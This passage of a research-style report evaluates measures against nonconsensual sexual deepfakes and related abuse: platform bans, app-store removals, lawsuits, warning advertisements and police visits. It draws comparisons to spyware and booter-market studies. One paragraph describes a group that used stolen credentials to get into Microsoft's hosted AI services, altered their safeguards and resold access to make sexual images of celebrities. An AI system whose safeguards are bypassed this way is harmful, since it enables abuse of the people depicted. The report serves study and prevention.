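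The day before, Civitai had announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. Its *Policy Update* (2025) called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to be done that week. The notice also cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the EU's AI Act. Legal pressure may well have influenced the payment companies, but they set the deadline, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not prohibit models.

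Cutting off a supplier works best when there are few substitutes, and card payment services are harder to replace than computing providers. In an earlier dispute over explicit images, Civitai told its users that it had found a possible new computing partner and that the affected feature could return as soon as the next day.

### What the Civitai ban achieved

Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Users had begun organizing an archive before that period, earlier in May. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that hundreds of people in a chat group were finding deleted models and putting them on Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI software.

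| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | Models on Civitai tagged as a celebrity, December 2024 | 34,439 |
| 404 Media | Models of real people that Civitai deleted after May 2025 | At least 50,000 |
| 404 Media | Deleted models that users had put on Hugging Face | Over 5,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | Models advertised as depicting real people, on eight sites, up to May 2026 | 935 |

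The archivists had saved at least a tenth of the deleted models when 404 Media counted them. The saved models may account for a larger share of use, because people tend to save what is popular. Before the ban, the 100 most downloaded celebrity models, 0.3 percent of the total, accounted for nearly 10 percent of downloads. An archive could therefore lack most of the files and still satisfy many users, although someone looking for a model of a little-known woman would more often find nothing.

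The count of 935 models can't be compared directly with the earlier count of tens of thousands because it comes from a different kind of search. Wang and colleagues used 99 keywords for prohibited services and counted only models that openly advertised one. They could easily have missed a file named after an actress with no other description. Their figure also includes copies on several sites. It is compatible with a large fall in the open supply, but only a repeat of the earlier count could show how large the fall was.

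The study's most quoted result has a similar problem. Of 8,318 models listed by one archive, 997 (12 percent) had already disappeared from Civitai, but this doesn't show what share of all deleted models survived. Most of the models in the study also produce sexual images or copyrighted characters and have nothing to do with real people.

A burst of models appeared on the archive on April 24, 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Wang and colleagues describe this as a mass migration, but people seem to have copied their models to the archive without leaving Civitai. The number of new models in the same category on Civitai hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. The burst could also have come from a single bulk import.

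Medeiros and colleagues found a brief rise in mentions of tools and other resources on 4chan in July and August 2025, and suggest that the Civitai ban may have moved such sharing there. The timing is weak evidence for this because their data begin on June 9, more than two weeks after the ban's announcement, which makes it impossible to tell whether the summer peak was unusual or whether sharing had already risen in May. The count would also rise if the thread became busier. Collecting posts from the same thread from earlier in 2025 and dividing mentions by total posts would address both problems.

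In July, a member wrote that the ban meant the community had to make new private models, and that they couldn't find one for either of two women they named. This suggests that the ban displaced some of the work and also made some targets harder to depict, at least for people who couldn't train a model themselves.

The same question applies to sellers in the Fiverr study. Three quarters of those offering AI sexual content had joined the site in 2025, compared with 28 percent of sellers in the mainstream categories. Dawoud and colleagues asked whether enforcement elsewhere had driven such services onto Fiverr, but a joining date doesn't show where a seller was before. If Fiverr regularly removes sellers who break its rules, those who remain will look new whenever they are counted. Only 1.4 percent of the listings required photographs of a real person, so most may have involved invented characters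 or consenting customers.

### Making removal harder to reverse

Hosts could make copying less effective by sharing the digital fingerprints of files they have removed. The researchers who supplied 404 Media's data had kept the fingerprints of the deleted models. Another host could use these to recognize exact copies, even if they had been renamed. This would miss altered files, but it would catch much of the archive as Wang and colleagues describe it. In their data, 424 accounts had uploaded 3,820 archived files, and four fifths of the storage pages had a blank or missing description, so moderators who rely on descriptions would learn little from most pages.

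Two companies that run models for paying customers offered 3,930 of the models in the study. If these companies refused abusive requests, they would stop customers who don't have a suitable graphics card from using the models for abuse, even if the model files stayed available to everyone else.

All these measures apply to files made in advance. Wang and colleagues gave 170 specialized models requests that matched their advertised purpose, and software rated the harmfulness of the results on a scale of 1 to 5. The specialized models scored 3.42, compared with 3.07 for the general models they were based on, so general models can evidently produce much of the same content. The test did not measure how well a model reproduced a particular woman's face, which is what a LoRA of her adds. But newer methods can reproduce a face from a single photograph, so removing LoRAs will protect fewer people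 over time.

### App stores, sign-in buttons and advertising

Undressing services depend on larger companies to bring them customers. After a nonprofit counted about a hundred such apps in Apple's and Google's stores in early 2026, both companies removed some of them. Removal stops new installations through the store, but the operator can submit another app or send people to a website. Removal should mainly deter casual users, including teenagers who would never look for a specialized forum. Many of the apps have innocent editing functions, so reviewers have to test what an app does rather than read its description.

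A sign-in button lets someone open an account with an existing Apple, Google or Discord login. It saves time and makes a dubious site look more trustworthy. In 2024 WIRED found such buttons on undressing sites, and Apple and Discord removed theirs from the sites WIRED had asked about. The operators could still register people by email. Removing a button is easy and doesn't burden lawful users, but it probably stops few people who have already decided to pay. A company could measure the effect by comparing how many visitors complete registration before and after the button is removed.

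Advertising matters more for services than for forums because a service needs a steady supply of new customers. In June 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued a Hong Kong company to stop it from advertising undressing apps on its platforms. Meta said the company had repeatedly got around its review process. A lawsuit can cover all the accounts an advertiser controls, while deleting a single advertisement leaves the advertiser able to post another. Neither measure affects existing customers or the referral links they post.

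### Why one service's referrals fell

Mentions of the most-promoted undressing service on Reddit fell sharply in October 2025, when its operator reserved the right to cancel referral credits. Most of the remaining mentions were complaints about lost credits. Medeiros and colleagues conclude that a provider's actions can reduce promotion.

This is plausible, since customers who no longer trust the reward have little reason to advertise. But other possible causes coincided with the fall. In October, Reddit users discussed an undressing app, which the paper does not name, that had stopped working. If it was the same service, the outage alone could explain much of the decline. The operator may also have cut rewards because promotion was already bringing in fewer customers, in which case the decline would have caused the new terms. Or Reddit's moderators may have started removing the service's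 links.

A better test would compare the service with several rivals that kept their rewards, using weekly counts from before and after the change. Promoters often advertise several services, and some moved to alternatives, so researchers would also need to add up mentions of all the services to see whether total promotion fell.

Even ending referrals completely might have a modest effect. A service would lose 20 percent of its new customers if each customer brings in an average of 0.2 others, and 50 percent if the average is 0.5. The operator in this case acted for its own reasons, so the episode doesn't show that regulators or payment companies could make other operators do the same.

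### What happened with spyware

Spyware has faced similar restrictions for longer. In August 2020 Google banned ads for products meant to track someone without permission, but it exempted products that let parents monitor their children. Many vendors already described their apps as tools for parents, and few had bought many search ads.

In 2019 the FTC settled its first case against a stalkerware developer, Retina-X, and barred it from selling monitoring apps unless it took steps to ensure lawful use. In 2021 it banned the company behind SpyFone and its chief executive from the surveillance business, and ordered them to delete data they had collected illegally. Orders like these can end a business, but they don't bind its competitors. LetMeSpy shut down in 2023 and pcTattletale in 2024 without any order from a regulator, both after hackers had exposed their data.

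Closing a spyware vendor can stop surveillance that is already under way, because the app usually sends the victim's messages and location to the vendor's server, where the buyer reads them. Undressing websites also depend on the operator's server, whereas a downloaded image model keeps working after its host removes it. Shutting down the operator is therefore more useful against spyware and undressing websites than against downloaded models.

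The effect of these measures on the number of victims is uncertain. Kaspersky's count of affected customers fell by more than half between 2019 and 2023, but the decline began before the SpyFone order. The advertising ban came during the pandemic, when many couples were at home together and had less use for remote tracking. Comparing banned vendors' customers with those of similar vendors that regulators did not act against would help separate the causes.

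Security software on the victim's phone can detect an app even when no regulator can reach its vendor, though some products miss many such apps. Deleting the app may alert the person who installed it, so a warning should come with advice on getting help before removing anything.

### Lawsuits and laws against suppliers

Public authorities have begun to treat undressing services as suppliers of abuse. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 undressing websites in August 2024 and reported in June 2025 that ten were offline or no longer accessible in California. A site that is inaccessible in California can still serve customers elsewhere. State attorneys general have also written to search engines and payment companies, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*. A letter costs less than a trial and may affect many services at once, but it relies on the companies' cooperation.

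In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used exposed customer credentials to get into its hosted AI services, altered what the services would do, and resold access with instructions. According to Microsoft, buyers used the access to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. A court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and reported that the seizure had led some of the group's members to blame one another.

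When its safeguards failed, Microsoft could still cancel the stolen credentials, study the group's activity in its own records and repair the weakness. Stability AI could do none of this for someone running Stable Diffusion at home. But Microsoft acted after the harm had happened, and other groups may have learned to hide stolen credentials better. The lawsuit is evidence that one group was disrupted, but no one has measured its effect on the number of fakes.

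Legislation differs mainly in how far up the supply chain it reaches:

| Place | Main rule | Position on tools |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers publishing and removal | Tool developers and people who share guides fall outside it |
| US states | Many laws cover sexual deepfakes, with varying protections | Several punish "creation" without making clear who counts as a creator |
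| England and Wales | Creating or requesting a sexual fake of an adult without consent has been a crime since February 2026 | In December 2025 the UK government announced a ban on undressing tools |
| European Union | The AI Act includes rules on labeling deepfakes | The EU has moved to ban undressing tools, but the starting date needs checking |

Medeiros and colleagues write that the EU ban on undressing tools will not take effect before December 2027. That may be a mistake, because the European Commission proposed postponing a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk systems, to the same date. Anyone planning around the ban can check the date in the published amendment.

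A rule restricting tools must specify which ones it covers. This is easy for a service that advertises undressing, but harder for a general image model, a face-swapping program or a LoRA of an actress, which can all produce the same picture but also have other uses. In the vague state laws, "creator" could mean the person who typed the request, the operator of the app or the developer of the underlying model. A law based on advertised purpose is easier to apply, but sellers can easily advertise a different purpose, as spyware companies have done.

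### Costs to lawful users and open research

Civitai's ban covered all depictions of real people, including harmless pictures and fan art of film characters played by recognizable actors. 404 Media points out that the deleted models included two of Vladimir Putin, which people might want for satire. The April rules strayed further from the problem of abuse by also banning fetishes that harm nobody when the characters are fictional. Payment companies can impose such rules without a public hearing, and they have good commercial reasons to prefer broad rules that are easy to check.

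Removing general software because some abusers use it would have a similar drawback. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 software projects on GitHub that used a model from their study. They identified only 15 as designed for harmful services and could not classify 240. The rest included 48 research projects and six tools for security or governance. Deleting everything connected to a suspect model would therefore affect many more lawful projects than abusive ones.

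Open-weight models also let people who study abuse classify sensitive material without sending it to an outside company. Restricting all powerful models to hosted products would remove that option and make it harder for independent researchers to examine how a model works or test a safeguard.

Narrower rules could avoid some of these drawbacks. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites require evidence of consent before hosting a model of a real person. This would not affect general models or models of fictional characters, and performers could publish models of themselves. But it would still exclude most satire, since few politicians would consent, and sites would have to collect identity documents from people who may have good reasons to keep their names private. Civitai said in its notice that it was working with partners on a system for verifying consent, and that it hoped this would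 allow models of consenting people to return.

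## Arrests, warnings and changing what communities teach

Closing sites and restricting tools leave the people who used them free to start again. Police, platforms and schools can also try to influence those people directly, by removing someone the community depends on, convincing members that they will get caught, discouraging beginners, or weakening the shared view that the abuse is acceptable. A single arrest may serve all of these aims, but each needs its own measure of success. Arresting a seller to cut off supply has worked if sales fall, even if nobody hears about it, whereas an arrest meant to frighten others can work only if they hear about it and believe they could be arrested too.

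### Arrests, sentences and seizures compared

The fullest comparison of such measures comes from the market for denial-of-service attacks. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) studied "booters", sites that sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Booters often bounce traffic off badly configured servers, so the researchers used records from decoy servers that attackers mistook for real ones. They checked these records against the running totals that booters display to attract customers, and found that the two series fell at the same times.

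They then modeled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019 with a regression of roughly this form:

log(expected attacks) = constant + trend + month + Easter + intervention

The month and Easter terms account for the rise in attacks during school holidays. The intervention term measures how far attacks fell below the level the other terms predict. For the December 2018 seizures it is −0.393, and exp(−0.393) is about 0.68, so there were about 32 percent fewer attacks than expected. The last column of the table multiplies each fall by its duration to show how many weeks' worth of normal attacks the intervention prevented.

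| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide (95% interval) | Duration | Normal weeks of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% (25–35%) | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing of a man linked to a major booter, December 2017 | 24% (15–32%) | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police seize a leading booter and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | 21% (12–30%) | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
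| Sentencing of an author of the Mirai attack software, and other events, October 2018 | 40% (34–46%) | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% (27–37%) | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

Collier and colleagues conclude that broad disruption works best and that publicized court cases have no consistent effect. They call the December 2018 operation the most effective "by some margin", but the last column doesn't support this, because the forum closure prevented more attacks and the drop around the October 2018 sentencing was just as large. They have reason to discount that drop because other events were disrupting the market at the time and several other sentencings had no visible effect. They also cite a study of online drug markets in which prominent sentences seemed to increase sales.

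The study's design makes it hard to attribute a drop in attacks to any one event. The researchers first looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's prediction, then matched these to events. There were about a dozen candidate events in less than three years, so even a random dip would often have fallen near one. Events also overlapped. In December 2016, during the 13 weeks of reduced attacks that the researchers attribute to the forum closure, police in many countries arrested 34 people and interviewed and cautioned 101 in an operation against booter customers. The arrests may have prolonged the reduction.

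Differences between countries strengthen the case that police action mattered. After the April 2018 seizure, attacks on the United States and several European countries fell. But attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146 percent for four weeks, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

### Police advertisements

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements aimed at young people who searched for booters. The advertisements, which appeared only in the UK, warned that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets had been growing through 2017, with a slope of 3.2 on the researchers' index. During the campaign the British slope was −0.1, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. British attacks began to grow again a few months after the advertisements stopped.

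Vu and colleagues report that the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, which would make it very cheap if it caused the change. Collier and colleagues think it mainly kept new customers out, by challenging a common belief that booting is harmless and practically legal. The University of Cambridge's *Prevention better than cure* cautions that such messages might not work on people already involved.

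Most later campaigns did not repeat the success. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) used the same source of attack data to evaluate seven campaigns in six European countries in 2021 and 2022, comparing each country with similar ones that had no campaign. Five campaigns had no statistically significant effect. Attacks fell by 36 percent in Portugal but rose by 30 percent during the second Dutch campaign. The advertisements may not have caused that rise, because the period before the campaign was short and came after an earlier campaign.

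These results are weaker evidence that the advertisements failed than they look. On one booter, 48 percent of the attacks against Dutch targets came from within the Netherlands. If that is typical, advertisements that dissuaded a fifth of Dutch customers would reduce attacks on the country by only about 10 percent. The estimate for the first Dutch campaign is compatible with anything from 24 percent fewer attacks to 46 percent more, so the study could easily have missed a drop of that size.

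Moneva and Leukfeldt also point out that British police were visiting suspected offenders and running workshops during the 2018 campaign. The visits may have made the warnings believable. Any new campaign should therefore test advertisements with and without visits.

In 2022 and 2023, police combined site seizures with several of these methods. They bought advertisements, visited some users and set up fake booters, which they revealed as police sites once someone had registered. Vu and colleagues found that forum members became more worried about arrest, but the number of attacks still recovered within about six weeks. Fear of arrest can evidently rise without a lasting fall in harm, perhaps because the most worried people were not responsible for most attacks.

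### What carries over to harassment

Undressing services resemble booters. Both have operators whom police can arrest, and customers who pay small sums, need little skill and may believe they are doing nothing serious. Many people find both kinds of service through search engines. A warning advertisement shown to people searching for an undressing service could therefore reach beginners when it might deter them. Victims and researchers could also see it, so it should link to help for victims as well as state the law.

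The warning has to match the law where it appears. Making a sexual fake of an adult without consent is a crime in England and Wales but not under US federal law, so a warning that called it a US federal crime would be false, and forum members could easily debunk it.

Advertisements are poorly suited to abusive partners, who may never search for a tool. Sugiura and colleagues describe a man who used his sleeping partner's thumb to unlock her phone, and others who got passwords through threats or violence. Joint accounts are another difficulty, because someone who looks through an account he legally shares may not be committing an offence.

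The Dutch reprisals should also worry anyone planning police visits to harassers. A booter customer who resents a warning may attack a police website, but a stalker may blame the woman he thinks reported him. Police should therefore talk to the victim about her safety before they contact him, and judge the visit partly by what happens to her afterward, because he may stop posting but start waiting outside her home.

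Measurement is the biggest obstacle. Researchers can count denial-of-service attacks, but they have no comparable record of fakes made in private or threats sent to one person.

### Warnings at the moment of choice

Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, tested warnings on a closely related kind of abuse. They built a men's fitness website and used it to advertise a fake pornography site, which promised free access to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. The 528 people who clicked on the advertisement were probably mostly young Australian men. Some went straight to the fake site's entrance page, while others first saw a warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, either as text or with an animation of a man being arrested.

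| | No warning | Text | Text and animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the advertisement | 102 | 177 | 249 |
| Reached the entrance page | 96 | 98 | 117 |
| Tried to enter | 61 (60%) | 76 (43%) | 94 (38%) |

Among people who reached the entrance page, 78 to 80 percent of those who had seen a warning tried to enter, compared with 64 percent of those who had not, evidently because the warnings had already turned away the less determined. The animation made no statistically significant difference.

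The three groups are suspiciously uneven, at 102, 177 and 249 visitors. The researchers explain that their method of random assignment does not guarantee equal numbers, but an equal three-way draw would almost never produce gaps this large. Either the odds were unequal, which would do no harm, or some visitors dropped out before anyone counted them, which could bias the comparison. The trial also measured attempts to enter rather than pictures uploaded, and some visitors may only have been curious. Even so, this is the most direct evidence here that a warning can deter image abuse. A similar trial could test a warning about sexual fakes of adults.

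Research on people who search for images of child sexual abuse uses much larger samples. In *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) varied the warnings on a dark web search engine, where more than 3 million searches triggered a warning in 140 days. Each warning linked to an anonymous self-help program. People clicked the link after 8.73 percent of warnings before the campaign and 15.67 percent during it. A new page layout that put the link first may explain part of this rise. But in the randomized comparison, every message with persuasive content did better than a neutral one, and messages about harm to children did best.

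That result is relevant to the excuse that nobody gets hurt. A message explaining how a fake harms the person in it might work better than a threat of arrest, particularly where users feel anonymous. But a click is not evidence that someone stopped, and people who search for child abuse images may respond differently from a boy who thinks he is playing a joke.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues also summarize an evaluation of a warning and chatbot on a large pornography site in Britain. Of 2.8 million users who triggered it, 82 percent made no further search for child abuse material in that session. Some would have stopped anyway or continued elsewhere, so the figure overstates what the warning achieved.

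### Visits, workshops and lessons

Police can also talk to people they suspect of minor offences. For *An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention* (2023), Bada, Hutchings and colleagues wrote to 182 people in Britain who had received a warning letter or police visit, or had attended a workshop on the law and careers in technology. Those who answered reported less offending afterwards. Workshop participants valued the chance to talk, but did not report significantly less offending than people who had received only a visit or letter.

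The survey can't show that the visits caused the improvement. People may hide offences from researchers who contact them because of a police warning, and many young offenders stop offending as they get older. The workshops may also have been more effective than they appear, if police invited the more serious offenders to them. Bada and colleagues recommend a randomized trial for these reasons.

They also list ways prevention can backfire. A warning may become a badge of honor, a forbidden activity may become more attractive, and a program may draw in young people who would have stopped on their own. They reviewed research on offline crime and found that boot camps and similar attempts to frighten offenders did not deter them and may have made them worse. Programs based on restorative justice, in which offenders face the harm they have done and try to repair it, had better results.

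A school lesson on deepfakes carries the same risks. Naming or demonstrating an app could introduce it to pupils who had never heard of it, as press coverage did with DeepNude. People who run courses for abusive partners also worry about teaching participants new techniques. School lessons can instead cover the harm, the law and what pupils can do when a friend shows them a fake.

An education authority could test whether a lesson works by giving it to randomly chosen schools a year before the others and surveying all the pupils anonymously. The survey should ask whether they have made or shared a fake. Counting only reports to teachers could make a good lesson look harmful, because the lesson should encourage more victims to come forward.

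Friends may have more influence than police or teachers. In the first Dutch advertising campaign, messages about social consequences, such as spoiling a game for one's friends, drew the most clicks. On the hacking forum that Taylor and colleagues studied, people planning revenge on a former partner mostly ignored the few strangers who objected. A group that exists to share sexual fakes will contain even fewer objectors, so efforts to change norms should start in classrooms, sports teams and gaming groups, where members have other reasons to stay.

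### Prosecutions of people who make fakes

In September 2026, an Ohio man became the first person sentenced under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. His sentence and the arrests in New York and Nice can stop the people involved, but it is too early to know whether they deter others. In October 2025, a 4chan member asked whether the new American law had led to any arrests for posting. Another said it had not and pointed out that people were still posting celebrity fakes every day. That answer is now out of date, and researchers could check whether members have noticed by comparing what they say about arrest before and after September 2026.

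How often police act probably matters more than the length of the Ohio sentence. The research Bada and colleagues review suggests that offenders respond more to the likelihood of getting caught than to the severity of the punishment. A hundred prompt police visits to people who posted fakes of classmates might therefore deter more abuse than one long prison term.

### The proposal to target teachers

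Medeiros and colleagues propose disrupting the people who teach newcomers on 4chan and extending legal liability to them. The study's figures do not establish that teachers cause newcomers to start making fakes, but teachers clearly save people time. The case for acting against teachers depends on how hard they are to replace.

Most are also hard to find because they post anonymously. The ten named members who attracted the most engagement wrote only about 290 teaching comments under their names, 8 percent of the total. Police would need records from the site or another service to identify the other writers.

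Overlap between teachers makes removal less effective still. Suppose a forum has 20 teachers, and each independently answers 10 percent of questions. The share of questions that get at least one answer is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A newcomer's chance of getting an answer is 79 percent with 15 teachers and 41 percent with five. Removing a quarter of the teachers would hardly affect newcomers, but removing three quarters would more than halve their chance of an answer if no one replaced them. A forum with only two or three teachers is therefore a much better target.

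Teachers may also be less willing to quit than the people who keep booters running. In their conference slides, Collier and colleagues recommend targeting the managers of booter servers, whose work is tedious and brings little status. Teachers get thanks and recognition, and an arrest might add to a teacher's reputation.

Written guides are easier to act against because 4chan members post the same links whenever a new thread opens. A company that hosts guides can delete any that explain how to make sexual images of real people, and block exact copies. But guides and teachers can replace each other. In October 2025, a newcomer asked for a copy of a guide, and a teacher had saved one. Moderators should therefore act at about the same time against the links, the reposted copies and the accounts that keep supplying them.

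Laws differ in how far they cover people who teach others to make fakes. In England and Wales, making a fake is now a crime, so the general offences of encouraging or assisting a crime could in principle cover someone who knowingly helps make one. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't cover teaching, and the constitution's protection of speech would make a broad ban on instructions hard to defend.

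A narrow law could require proof that the teacher knew the learner wanted a sexual image of a real person without consent, and meant to help. It should exempt research, journalism and work with victims. It would not cover general tutorials on training an image model, which also serve artists and people making pictures of themselves. This leaves a real gap, because a member using a general tutorial needs only to supply different photographs. But closing the gap would restrict a great deal of lawful teaching, and Medeiros and colleagues themselves warn against overly broad liability.

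Pressure on teachers can also push them into private groups. Some experienced 4chan members said they shared material in such groups because they believed the law did not apply there. Fewer beginners will learn if only committed members can find these groups, but if teachers invite newcomers, investigators will lose sight of the teaching without reducing it.

### Matching the aim to the stage

Choosing an intervention takes four steps:

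1. Establish how far adoption has gone, using evidence of repeated use rather than mentions of the tool.
2. Choose one main aim and name the people whose behavior should change.
3. Before starting, record the current level of that behavior and find a similar community or region that will not get the intervention.
4. Check the results after three and twelve months against the signs in the table.

| Stage of adoption | Main aim | Sign of failure at three months | Sign of failure at twelve months |
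|---|---|---|---|
| Members are curious, but few have tried the tool | Discourage beginners with quiet warnings in search results | First attempts rise as fast as in the comparison group | Several members use the tool repeatedly |
| A few makers and teachers supply the rest | Remove those people and their guides | Newcomers get useful answers as often as before | As many new makers appear as in the comparison group |
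| A simple service brings in people from outside | Discourage beginners, and arrest the operator where possible | First-time customers are as common in regions with warnings as in those without | Customers have moved to another service, and surveys find no fewer victims |
| Use is routine and members approve of it | Weaken the norm among friends and classmates, and make police action visible | People treat a warning as a joke or a badge of honor | Anonymous surveys find the same attitudes and as much use as in the comparison group |

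Good results at three months are only provisional. The longest worldwide fall in denial-of-service attacks that Collier and colleagues measured lasted 13 weeks, and 15 weeks in some countries, so a first check at three months could detect an effect that is about to disappear. Retaliation against victims is a reason to change course immediately, regardless of the other results.
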